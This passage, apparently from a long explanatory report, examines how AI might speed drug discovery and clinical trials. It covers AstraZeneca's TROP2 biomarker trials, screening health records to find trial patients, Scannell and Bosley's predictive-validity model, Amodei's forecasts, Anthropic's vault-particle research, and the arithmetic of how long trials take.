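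The companies changed AVANZAR's main endpoints in January 2025, after the trial had begun. They limited the main biomarker analysis to nonsquamous patients and added an analysis of all nonsquamous patients, whether biomarker-positive or negative. This is legitimate if nobody had seen AVANZAR's own results, but the statistics must allow for the companies having two chances of success. Oncology Pipeline's *Datroway and Trodelvy's new breast cancer battle* reports that the companies originally expected results in the second half of 2025 but have postponed them twice. In August 2026 Fierce Pharma still expected them by the end of the year.

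The companies are already relying on the biomarker in another phase 3 trial, TROPION-Lung07. In January 2026 they added TROP2-positive patients to its main endpoints. If AVANZAR shows that the biomarker doesn't work, that choice will look like a mistake.

### Finding those patients in health records

A company that knows which patients it wants still has to find them. A trial can have dozens of entry rules, such as a diagnosis, an age range, earlier treatments, healthy kidneys and no recent heart attack. Traditionally, a nurse or research coordinator checks patients' records against each rule.

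Software can first use the standardized parts of a record, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory results, to rule out people who plainly don't qualify. A language model then reads the doctors' notes, which often contain important details, such as why a patient stopped taking a drug. It labels each eligibility rule "met", "not met" or "unclear", ideally pointing to the sentence it relied on. Staff check the likely matches, the patients' doctors approach them, and those who agree come in for tests.

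Such software can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a hospital group has 100,000 records and 500 eligible patients. A program that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce a list of 1,445 people, of whom 450 are eligible. A coordinator would reject about two out of three, but would read 1,445 records instead of 100,000. The 50 eligible people the program missed would probably never hear about the trial.

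Records can also be out of date or incomplete. A patient may have had chemotherapy at another hospital, or stopped taking a drug that the record still lists. And if a trial depends on a new biomarker, the records won't include it. No ordinary hospital measures the TROP2 ratio, so software could find people with the right kind of lung cancer, but the company would still have to test their tumours.

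AstraZeneca is trying to do this on a large scale with Oracle. The companies announced the project in October 2026 as a non-binding agreement and did not disclose the financial terms, according to pharmaphorum. It starts in Abu Dhabi with the health company M42, which has been working with Oracle on unified patient records for the whole United Arab Emirates. Those records should help with the problem of patients who have been to several hospitals.

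The Abu Dhabi programme will look for people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, make sure they get the care that guidelines recommend, and improve recruitment for trials. These aims partly conflict, because some patients will no longer qualify for a trial once they are properly treated. High blood pressure is also so common that patients are easier to find than for most diseases. The projects AstraZeneca plans in cancer and rare diseases, in the US, Europe and the Middle East, will be a better test of the approach.

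The project is too new to have shown any effect on recruitment. Across the industry, enrolment slowed in 2025 even though many companies were already using AI. Stricter entry rules may have hidden some benefit, but any time AI saved was not enough to reverse the trend. Enrolment takes about 16 months, so halving it would save about eight. That would be valuable, but it is a small part of clinical development, and it would not shorten the time researchers must follow patients after they enrol.

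Software also can't make anyone agree to take part. Patients may live too far away or not want to risk getting the placebo. Pharmaphorum notes that keeping people in a trial is as hard as finding them.

### Other laboratories, small groups and narrow approvals

An image-based test has to work on slides from laboratories its developers have never seen. Laboratories prepare tissue differently, stain it for different lengths of time and use different scanners. AstraZeneca's ratio is partly protected from these differences. If a laboratory's stain comes out twice as dark everywhere, the measurements for both parts of the cell double and the ratio stays the same.

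It has less protection against a background tint. Suppose the stain measures 0.60 in a cell's membrane and 0.45 in its cytoplasm. The ratio is 0.571, just above the cut-off. If a laboratory's method adds 0.20 to both measurements, the ratio falls to 0.552, below the cut-off. If this happened in enough cells, a negative tumour would test positive. TROPION-Lung17 reduces this risk by testing all samples centrally, but that also means it will show little about how the test would perform in ordinary hospitals. Oncology Pipeline raised the questions of how the test would fit into laboratories' routine work and what doctors should do when there isn't enough tissue.

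Narrow groups are also hard to recruit. About 2 to 4 percent of people with non-small cell lung cancer have mutations in the gene HER2, according to Fierce Pharma. At 3 percent, a company would have to test nearly 5,700 people to find the 170 in the example above, unless hospitals had already tested them. The companies running another Datroway trial, TROPION-Lung12, planned to enrol 660 people but stopped at 24, according to Oncology Pipeline. The trial was open only to people who had had a very early lung tumour completely removed and who also had tumour DNA in their blood or other signs of high risk. Daiichi Sankyo blamed "operational complexity", so the entry rules may not have been the only cause.

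Selecting patients doesn't guarantee success either. In August 2026 AstraZeneca's volrustomig failed in a phase 3 trial that the company had limited to lung cancer patients with lower levels of a protein called PD-L1.

When an enriched trial succeeds, the regulator will usually approve the drug only for patients like those in it. If AVANZAR succeeded only in patients who tested positive, about a third of people with nonsquamous tumours would probably not get the drug. Most of them would be better off with something else, but any the test had misclassified would miss a treatment that could have helped them. The company would also have fewer customers, which may be why it kept results in all nonsquamous patients among AVANZAR's main endpoints.

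Narrow approvals mean that treating a whole disease takes many drugs. AstraZeneca wants to have medicines for more than half of all lung cancer patients by 2030. It estimates that Orpathys could help only 3 to 5 percent of Western patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Each further group of that size needs its own drug and trial.

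## What is known of human biology, and whether AI can fill the gaps

Drug companies could choose targets and patients better if they knew more about how diseases work. Their leaders give this lack of knowledge as a main reason for doubting that AI will soon cure most diseases. The AI companies reply that AI can supply much of the missing knowledge.

### What "5 percent" could mean

Narasimhan estimated that science understands about 5 percent of what happens in the body. He said AI models learn and predict code and language much better than biology because people understand far more of those. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期*, reports that he disagrees with the AI industry about how long it will take to fill the gap in knowledge. He doesn't claim that AI can't fill it.

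Other executives would give a different number. DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长* (2026), an account of a podcast interview with Eli Lilly's Ricks, has 10 percent in its headline.

Nobody has measured either figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Measuring them would require a list of everything that happens in the body, including what scientists haven't discovered yet, and the result would depend on what was listed. For protein shapes, the figure would be close to 100 percent, because AlphaFold has predicted nearly all of them. It would be close to zero for the effects of changing two genes at once, since about 19,000 protein-coding genes make 180 million pairs and laboratories have tested very few of them.

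Even a single item can be hard to score. It isn't obvious, for example, whether scientists understand vaults, the hollow particles that Anthropic's biologists have been studying. A typical human cell probably contains about 10,000 of them. Scientists know that a mammal's vault consists mainly of 78 copies of one protein, and they know its shape in detail. But four decades after vaults were discovered, scientists still don't know what they are for, according to Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*.

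A low percentage also doesn't show that a particular disease is far from a cure. Developing statins required one fact about cholesterol, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But scientists could know 90 percent of what happens in a brain with Alzheimer's disease and still have no treatment if the missing 10 percent included the cause.

Narasimhan's comparison with code and language has a further weakness. Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of text, not from linguists' theories of language. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, although nobody could reliably calculate how a protein folds from physics alone. An AI model can therefore predict something that people don't understand if it has enough examples with the right answers.

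Biology has few such examples for the questions that matter most to drug companies, such as what happens to patients when a drug blocks a certain protein for two years. A programmer can run new code and see within seconds whether it works, but each answer about a drug takes a trial. So Narasimhan is probably right that biology is harder for AI than code, but more because data is scarce than because biology is poorly understood. That is slightly better news for the AI companies, because they can pay for more data.

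### Ricks on language models

In an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, which Fortune reported in March 2026, Ricks said language models are weak at biology and chemistry because they are "trained on the human language" and not on the language of those sciences. He said people are themselves still "like a toddler in the language of biology". Machines can predict a protein's structure well, but he estimated that this is perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. He wants many narrow models, each trained on data for one kind of prediction, because biology doesn't follow the same rules everywhere.

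The remark about chemistry quickly became outdated. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that between 22 and 35 percent of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. In a second test, Claude was given a contract laboratory's raw measurements of some chemicals and a two-sentence instruction. It finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33 percent.

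Ricks's larger point is more convincing. A laboratory can quickly check both of these results, and neither task involves finding out what causes a disease. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes another project, for which two companies tested 211 of Claude's designs. Scorpion toxins are an unusually easy target to choose, because researchers already know that the toxins are what harms the patient.

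### Four drugs that failed

"Biology is complicated" is true but vague. It covers several different problems, and each has defeated real drugs.

Doctors often give a single name to several diseases. Mepolizumab is an antibody that blocks a signal that keeps eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, alive. In 2007 Flood-Page and colleagues reported that it had no clear benefit in a trial of 362 people with asthma. Haldar and colleagues then tried it on 61 people with severe asthma whose airways contained many eosinophils. Over 50 weeks, patients on the drug had an average of 2.0 serious attacks, compared with 3.4 on placebo. The FDA approved mepolizumab in 2015 for this kind of asthma. "Asthma" had been too broad a description of the disease. Marcus makes the same objection to forecasts of a cure for cancer, which is "more than one thing".

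Cells can also get around a drug. Many melanomas have a mutation in the gene BRAF that makes the cells grow, and vemurafenib, which blocks the mutant protein, shrinks about half of those tumours. Some bowel cancers have the same mutation, so doctors expected the drug to work there too. Kopetz and colleagues (2015) gave it to 21 such patients, and one patient's tumour shrank substantially. Prahallad and colleagues had already found the likely reason in 2012. In bowel cancer cells, blocking BRAF also stops the suppression of another growth signal, EGFR, so the cells keep growing. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, so they can't escape this way. Patients with bowel cancer lived longer when doctors later combined a BRAF blocker with an EGFR blocker.

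A protein may also do different jobs in different tissues. Ricks's company, Lilly, learned this from semagacestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. It blocks an enzyme that produces amyloid-beta, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. Genetic evidence also supported the target, since inherited faults in parts of this enzyme cause an early form of the disease. But the enzyme also cuts many other proteins, including one that controls how cells develop in the skin, gut and immune system. Lilly stopped its trials in 2010, after more than 1,500 people had joined the first. Patients on the drug had declined faster than those on placebo, and more of them had developed skin cancer.

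The fourth problem is that animal results predict human results poorly. AstraZeneca's NXY-059 reduced brain damage in rats and monkeys after a stroke. It showed a small benefit in one phase 3 trial, then none in a second with more than 3,000 patients. Laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, and researchers induce the stroke, so they know exactly when it began. O'Collins and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,026 experimental stroke treatments. The 114 that had gone on to trials in people had worked no better in animals than the rest, so the animal results had hardly helped researchers choose which treatments to test in people.

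Animal tests can miss harm as well. In a 1993 trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, seven of 15 patients developed liver failure and five died. The drug had not caused this damage in the animals tested beforehand.

Faster molecule design would not have saved any of these drugs. Mepolizumab and vemurafenib worked as their chemists intended, and semagacestat blocked its enzyme. The companies lacked a way to find out, before a large trial, what each drug would do in the patients they planned to treat.

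### Why a better test is worth more than more compounds

In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley worked out how much such a test would be worth. Scannell had earlier coined "Eroom's law", the usual name for the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research. It is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The fall is puzzling because chemists became able to make and screen compounds hundreds of times faster over the same period.

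Their answer depends on what they call predictive validity, the correlation between how well compounds do in a laboratory or animal test and how well they would do in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks compounds perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that both test scores and true quality follow a bell curve, and the company picks the compound with the highest score out of N. The expected true quality of its choice is

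quality = ρ × m(N)

Here ρ is the correlation, and m(N) is how far the best of N scores typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. m(N) grows very slowly, from 3.85 for 10,000 compounds to 4.86 for a million.

| Compounds screened | Quality if ρ = 0.4 | Quality if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the choice about as much as screening 100 times as many compounds. In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can likewise outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds. A company gains nothing by screening more compounds if the correlation is zero, and for stroke it may have been close to zero.

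This distinction helps sort claims about AI. A model that searches a billion molecules instead of a million raises N, while a model that predicts more accurately what a drug will do in patients raises ρ. Much of the progress described so far, such as faster design rounds and bigger digital libraries, raises N. Better choice of targets and better predictions of toxicity raise ρ.

The argument is hard to apply because nobody knows the real correlations. Companies give people only the compounds that passed the earlier tests, so they rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done. A team that invents a test with a correlation of 0.5 may not be able to prove that the new test is better than the old one until dozens of drugs have been through trials. AI developers who want to improve ρ also can't tell quickly whether they have succeeded.

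### Models that predict how cells respond

The most direct way to try to raise ρ is to build a model of a cell. In the lung example, biologists could use such a model to predict what happens in a patient's lung cells when a drug blocks the enzyme, including whether another pathway takes over.

The training data come mostly from experiments in which biologists switch individual genes on or off in many cells, or treat the cells with chemicals. They then measure how active every gene is in each cell. The model learns to predict gene activity after a change that isn't in its training data. Prediction is necessary because there are too many combinations to test. Testing all 180 million pairs of genes in a single cell type, at 100 cells per pair, would take 18 billion cells. State, a model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, used data from a little over 100 million treated cells.

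*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) reports tests of seven deep learning models, five of them already pretrained on large amounts of cell data. One test used data from leukaemia cells in which biologists had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of switching on the other pairs.

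The simple method added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If switching on one gene doubles the activity of gene X and switching on another triples it, the method predicts a sixfold rise from both. None of the deep learning models beat it. They were also poor at finding gene pairs whose combined effect differed from this prediction. That is a serious failing for drug discovery, because the escape route in bowel cancer is an interaction of this kind.

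Later that year, Miller and colleagues argued that researchers had been scoring the models badly, because some common measures hardly penalise a model that predicts the same average response to every change. They found that deep learning models did beat that average on better measures. The two results are compatible, because beating an average is easier than beating the sum of two measured effects. In the first paper, pretraining on other gene-switching experiments helped, while pretraining on ordinary, undisturbed cells helped only a little. More data from gene-switching experiments may therefore improve the models considerably.

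Both papers are from 2025 and tested models that are now old by AI standards, so they don't show how good the best models can now become. Their data also come from cells in a dish, a limitation that will last longer. A perfect model of a bowel cancer cell might have predicted vemurafenib's failure, but a perfect model of a nerve cell could have confirmed that semagacestat lowers amyloid-beta without predicting the drug's effects on patients' skin.

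### Amodei's argument about discovery

Amodei answered many of these objections in advance in his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that experiments take time, clean data are scarce and biology is very complex, and he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he thinks sceptics are wrong to picture AI as a tool that analyses existing data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run.

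He argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or change living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes and cheap DNA sequencing. They are valuable because they make complex biology easier to study and produce data that scientists lacked. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that powerful AI would supply the talent. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

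Amodei offers several reasons to think that talent is what limits these discoveries:

- The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill and not luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
- Successful projects have often been small and poorly funded.
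- Most don't depend on each other, so many teams of AI systems could work on them at once.

This argument is better than most of the executives acknowledged in their replies. Pointing out that people understand 5 percent of biology doesn't refute it, because the argument is about how fast that share could grow. Amodei repeated the conclusion on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, saying that AI and people together could achieve a century of progress in ten years, according to 赵.

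The evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. The importance of the bacterial DNA is easy to see in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s knew of thousands of other curiosities, and most led nowhere. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money, better students and better equipment, which helps them make another. Neither "more than half of progress" nor "5 percent" is a measurement.

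If we take that half at face value, the overall speed-up depends on whether the two halves proceed separately or one after the other. If they proceed separately and only the major discoveries go ten times faster, total progress goes 5.5 times faster, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. If each advance needs a major discovery and then an equally long period of ordinary follow-up work, a tenfold speed-up in discovery makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Amodei gets the full tenfold increase by assuming that everything else mostly follows from the big discoveries. The history of CRISPR gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Scientists showed in 2012 that it could cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators first approved a medicine based on it, Vertex's treatment for blood disorders, in late 2023.

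His forecast for cancer is also a little generous. He notes death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year and suggests AI could cut deaths by 95 percent or more. At 2 percent a year, death rates would fall 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years. Some of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which AI can't compress into a decade.

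In the part of his essay that matters most to drug companies, Amodei briefly suggests that AI could develop animal and cell models, or even simulations, that better predict what will happen in people. These would raise Scannell and Bosley's correlation, and would have helped with at least three of the four failures above. But he presents them as an "even more optimistic" possibility, and spends much more of the essay on discoveries in general. Narasimhan accepts that regulators might ask for less testing if scientists could predict confidently how a drug behaves in the body, but he doesn't expect that soon.

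### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic has itself begun to test the idea of a virtual biologist. Its laboratory has been running since spring 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Human scientists do all the physical work, and the laboratory doesn't handle germs that can infect people.

Its first announced result, in September, was the possible gene-editing mechanism that prompted Amodei's forecast that month. About 950 copies of Claude searched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and found a family of enzymes whose genes sit next to repeated sequences, as in CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same ones for four years. If so, people had already found the enzymes, though Claude may have found them much faster.

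The work on vaults, which Anthropic announced on 4 November in *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026), is a more detailed test. Until then, scientists had seen vaults only in organisms with complex cells, such as animals. Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein and found them in bacteria, in similar single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses that infect bacteria.

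WATTBA's *Anthropic bepaalt met AI voor het eerst de vorm van een raadselachtig* (2026) describes how the team then narrowed down the candidates by experiment. They chose 44 proteins and first made them in test tubes without living cells. They then made the best 24 in the bacterium *E. coli*, where 15 stayed dissolved instead of clumping. Seven of those formed shells that looked like vaults, and electron microscope images of frozen samples confirmed the shape of four. The shell they studied most closely has 96 copies of its protein and encloses about 25 percent more space than a human vault.

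Two changes cut the purification step, which gets vaults out of cells and ready for the microscope, from about three days to 90 minutes. Claude helped the team switch to a column of porous beads, in which large particles travel around the beads and come out ahead of smaller molecules. It also suggested putting the contents of the broken cells straight into the column. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) reports that Claude then ran existing image-processing software under human guidance and produced a first complete structure in 34 hours. The final version took about a week, while Anthropic estimates that the usual process takes several weeks. The whole project took less than four months.

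Claude also made mistakes. It designed a faulty plan for growing cells, which delayed the project by two weeks. With three days saved per purification, the team would have needed about five purifications to make up for this delay. Claude also skipped a standard step in early image processing and produced a flawed structure, which the researchers caught.

Even so, this is evidence for part of Amodei's argument. Claude took part in nearly every stage, from the database search to the design of 15 altered proteins, and it changed how the team did the experiment. The work also weakens Ricks's contrast between language models and narrow scientific ones, because a language model can operate specialised software.

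The discovery is much weaker evidence that AI can fill the gaps that make drugs fail. The team discovered what a new vault looks like, and predicting or measuring shapes was already the strongest part of the field. They haven't shown that the bacteria and viruses make these shells in nature, and the function of vaults is still unknown. Biologists often find out what a part does by removing it, but mice without individual vault components survive. Vaults may matter only in certain conditions, and biologists have to guess which ones before they can test them.

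Anthropic is also trying to remove the wait for people to do laboratory work. Its *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to control microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. Connecting such equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic expects the standard to cut this to hours or minutes, after which experiments could run day and night. This should help a great deal with work on bacteria, which can double in 20 minutes, but much less with a study of a slow disease in mice, because the animals would still need months to fall ill.

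## Why clinical trials take years, and what could shorten them

A slow disease may take years to get worse, so a trial has to run for a long time to show whether a drug helps. But companies also spend much of the ten years of clinical development on paperwork, finding hospitals and patients, and deciding what to do next. AI has a better chance of shortening those parts than the wait for the disease to get worse.

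### Where the ten years go

A trial starts with a protocol, the plan that sets out who may join, what they will take and what researchers will measure. An ethics committee, and usually a regulator, must approve it. For a first human trial in the US, the FDA has 30 days to object. The company then opens sites, the hospitals and clinics that will treat the patients. Each site must sign a contract, train its staff and receive the drug before it can recruit anyone.

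The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university group that surveys the industry, has measured some of these steps. According to CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*, in 2014–18 start-up took an average of 145 days, running a pivotal trial (the kind a company relies on for approval) took 854, and the step around the last patient's last visit took 36. All three had grown longer since 2008–13.

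Companies also lose time between trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts these gaps at 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. They grew by three months in 2025, which would bring them to about 20 months, longer than it takes to enrol the patients for a typical trial. Brian O'Dwyer blames late decisions and teams that aren't ready for the next trial in an article for Applied Clinical Trials. He runs clinical development at IQVIA, which sells help with these problems.

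The invented lung drug took ten years from first human dose to approval. Here is one plausible way to divide those 120 months, adding its three trials together:

| Part | Months |
|---|---|
| Approving the plans and opening sites | 11 |
| Recruiting patients | 32 |
| Treating and following patients after the last one joins | 40 |
| Checking and analysing the data | 7 |
| Gaps between trials | 15 |
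| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Regulator's review | 12 |

Treatment and follow-up take only a third of the time, and the review takes a tenth. The other 68 months are spent mostly on organisation, which better software could help with.

### What AI has saved so far

Choosing trial sites is one of the clearest uses of AI. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* reports that 10 to 30 percent of the sites companies open never enrol a patient, while the best enrol two to four times as many as the median site. Suppose the lung drug's phase 3 trial has 150 sites, of which 30 recruit nobody and the other 120 take 16 months to find 1,800 patients. If software replaced those 30 with sites that recruit at the average rate of the other 120, recruitment would take just under 13 months.

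Novartis has built a system that simulates a trial's operations, compares sites and tests what would happen if a site dropped out, according to Swissinfo. In 2023 the company used AI to plan a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio. It chose the sites in a two-hour meeting instead of the usual four to six weeks, Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* reports. Novartis also enrolled only 13 more patients than its target. But the trial measures heart attacks and similar events, so researchers must follow the patients for years, and saving up to six weeks shortens it only slightly.

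GSK wants to make all its trials 15 percent faster with AI and other digital tools. These tools have helped the company save about £8 million on late-stage studies, according to DZRH's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. That is a small saving for a company of GSK's size, given that AstraZeneca spends $300 million to $500 million on a single phase 3 trial.

AI also writes documents. Anthropic's founders told investors that their company's work can cut the time to write a trial report "from months to minutes", according to Constantin. People still have to check the report, and no one can write up the results until the trial has produced them. In the lung example, instant reports might save a few months out of 120.

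The broadest measurement comes from a Tufts survey. Ken Getz reports in *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* that AI cut the time for the tasks it was used on by an average of 18 percent, and that only 11 percent of companies had fully adopted it. *The Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains that the survey had 302 responses, some from technology vendors. People who sell software or have just bought it may well overestimate its benefits. If the 18 percent applied to all 68 months of organisational work on the lung drug, it would save about a year.

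Later Tufts work looked at AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Using a model built with the trial software company Medable, the group estimated that agents could shorten development by about 18 weeks, or 3.5 percent of ten years, mainly through faster enrolment, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *AI can deliver gains of $21m per drug development programme*. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) similarly reports that AI could save months in cancer trials. These are projections for agents doing parts of the present process. A company that rebuilt its trials around AI might save more.

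By 2023 some companies had made larger savings, halving the time it took to sign up patients by using AI to search health records and insurance claims, according to Medical Brief. If AI halved every organisational part of the lung drug's development, human testing and review would take seven years and two months.

### Novartis's figures

Novartis gives the clearest numbers for the whole process of developing a drug. It says AI might save up to two of the four years it spends on early research, and it hopes to cut the total from 12 years to eight within a decade.

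| Early research | Everything after it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| None | 8 years | 8 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |

Even if AI chose a target and produced a fully tested drug candidate overnight, patients would still wait eight years for it. If early research took a more realistic two years, Novartis would also have to cut those eight years by a quarter to reach its goal.

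This arithmetic assumes that the four years and the 12 start at the same point, and that the remaining eight cover all the human testing and the review. Neither Stenlund nor 赵 reports how Novartis defines these periods. Adding its four early years to IQVIA's median of ten for clinical development gives 14 years, two more than Novartis's total. Novartis may run faster trials than the median company, or it may be measuring something slightly different. If human testing and review take ten years, halving early research would bring the total to 12 years and removing it would still leave ten, so the eight-year goal would depend even more on changing trials.

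"Within a decade" is ambiguous too. It could mean that drugs approved in 2036 will have taken eight years, in which case companies must start work on them in 2028. It could also mean that projects begun in 2036 will take eight years, in which case their drugs will be approved in 2044. Narasimhan told the *Financial Times* that even a four-year cut would take ten years to achieve, which fits either reading.

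Novartis's other goal is to raise the success rate from 8 percent to 12 percent, which would reduce the number of candidates for each approved drug from 12.5 to about eight. Regeneron's *George’s Five Principles for Radical Innovation* says the industry's success rate is already 12 percent, so the goal is ambitious only if Novartis's starting figure of 8 percent is right. The recent Citeline figures suggest that 8 percent is right or even a little high.

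A higher success rate increases the number of drugs a company gets approved each year, while faster development mainly makes them arrive sooner. A company that puts 25 candidates a year into trials, with 8 percent succeeding, gets two approvals a year. If the success rate rises to 12 percent, it gets three. If its trials instead become four years shorter, each drug arrives four years sooner, but after the transition the company still gets two approvals a year.

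### Counting back from 2036

Amodei's forecast of "less than a decade" runs until late 2036. If human testing takes seven years, the first dose must come by late 2029. If early research takes two years with AI's help, the company must choose its target by late 2027. If testing takes eight years, as in Novartis's figures, the first dose must come by late 2028 and the company must choose its target now, in late 2026.

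Each disease would need many drug candidates. At an 8 percent success rate, a company would need 28 to have a 90 percent chance of at least one approval, assuming each succeeds or fails independently. At 12 percent it would need 19. The real numbers are higher, because candidates that share a target tend to fail together. There would also be little time for second attempts, because a team that learned in 2032 that its target was wrong could not start again and finish by 2036.

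By the same arithmetic, Yancopoulos is right that AI won't turn 15 years into five for a drug like the lung drug, unless researchers can also shorten follow-up. If ten of the 15 years are clinical development, removing everything before the first dose still leaves ten. Halving all the organisational parts of the lung drug's trials as well leaves just over seven. Even if those parts took no time, follow-up and review would take four years and four months.

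The length of follow-up depends heavily on the disease. According to CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*, the three phases take almost 12 years in total for cancer drugs, compared with almost eight for other drugs. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* reports that, among drugs approved in 2008–18, the average time from the start of trials to approval was 84 months for infection drugs and about 108 for brain and nervous system drugs. Two of the four diseases in Anthropic's video, Alzheimer's and mental illness, are in the slower brain and nervous system group, and cancer drugs take even longer.

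### Amodei's argument that better drugs need shorter trials

Amodei thinks trials could be shorter. In his 2024 essay, he argued that they are slow largely because they have to test drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. If AI produced drugs that plainly worked, the trials could be smaller and faster.

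The statistics support him. In a trial that compares survival in two equal groups, what matters is the number of deaths, d, that researchers must observe:

d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one, and z₁ and z₂ are the same as in the formula for enrichment. A trial must record about 840 deaths to show that a drug cuts the death rate by 20 percent, and about 90 to show that it cuts the rate by half.

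Suppose a trial enrols 50 patients a month until enough deaths have occurred. The table shows how long this takes for a fast disease and a slow one.

| Median survival on the old treatment | Drug cuts death rate by 20% | Drug cuts death rate by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 months | 10 months |
| 10 years | 87 months | 29 months |

A much better drug shortens both trials by about two-thirds. But testing the better drug for the slow disease still takes nearly as long as testing the mediocre drug for the fast one.

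In an Alzheimer's trial, for example, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) tested the antibody lecanemab in 1,795 people for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, patients on placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21, a difference of 0.45. If decline is steady, a drug that stopped the disease completely would produce the same difference in about five months. Researchers would still want to know whether the effect lasted, and in a trial to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy people, they would have to wait for some participants to become ill.

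Safety testing is harder to shorten. If none of 500 patients on a drug has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 170 people. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 patients. A ten-month trial also can't detect harm that takes two years to appear, however well the drug works.

Amodei later went further, speculating in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo, a geneticist by training who campaigns for faster trials, points to osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Results in rats without ovaries predict so well how a drug will work in women that 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis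 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that certainty about a drug makes its trial quick. It is a weaker reply to Amodei's original point, which was about how well drugs work. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial than one that prevented a third of them. His point therefore depends on how many of AI's drugs will be that effective, and there is little evidence on that so far.

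### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's favourite precedent is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months. He thinks even that was too slow and that about two months would have been enough.

Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020 and began the main trial in late July. It enrolled more than 43,000 people. By November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. The FDA authorised emergency use in December, less than eight months after the first dose, and gave full approval the following August.

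The trial was quick partly because the vaccine worked well, which fits Amodei's argument. But the disease was also spreading fast, so a few months were enough to produce 170 cases. Researchers already knew from related viruses which protein to target. Governments paid for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they worked, companies combined trial phases they would normally run in sequence, and volunteers were easy to find.

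Companies could copy some of this for other diseases. For instance, they could shorten the gaps between trials by planning phase 3 while phase 2 is still running. This would cost more, because most of the plans would be for drugs that then fail, though a higher success rate would reduce the waste. Alzheimer's trials would still take longer than trials for a respiratory infection, because Alzheimer's progresses more slowly than the infection spreads.

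### Surrogate endpoints, and where they misled

When the outcome that matters takes a long time to appear, researchers can measure something that changes sooner. This has worked especially well for HIV. Trials that waited for patients to develop AIDS or die took years, but the amount of virus in the blood changes within weeks and predicts those outcomes well.

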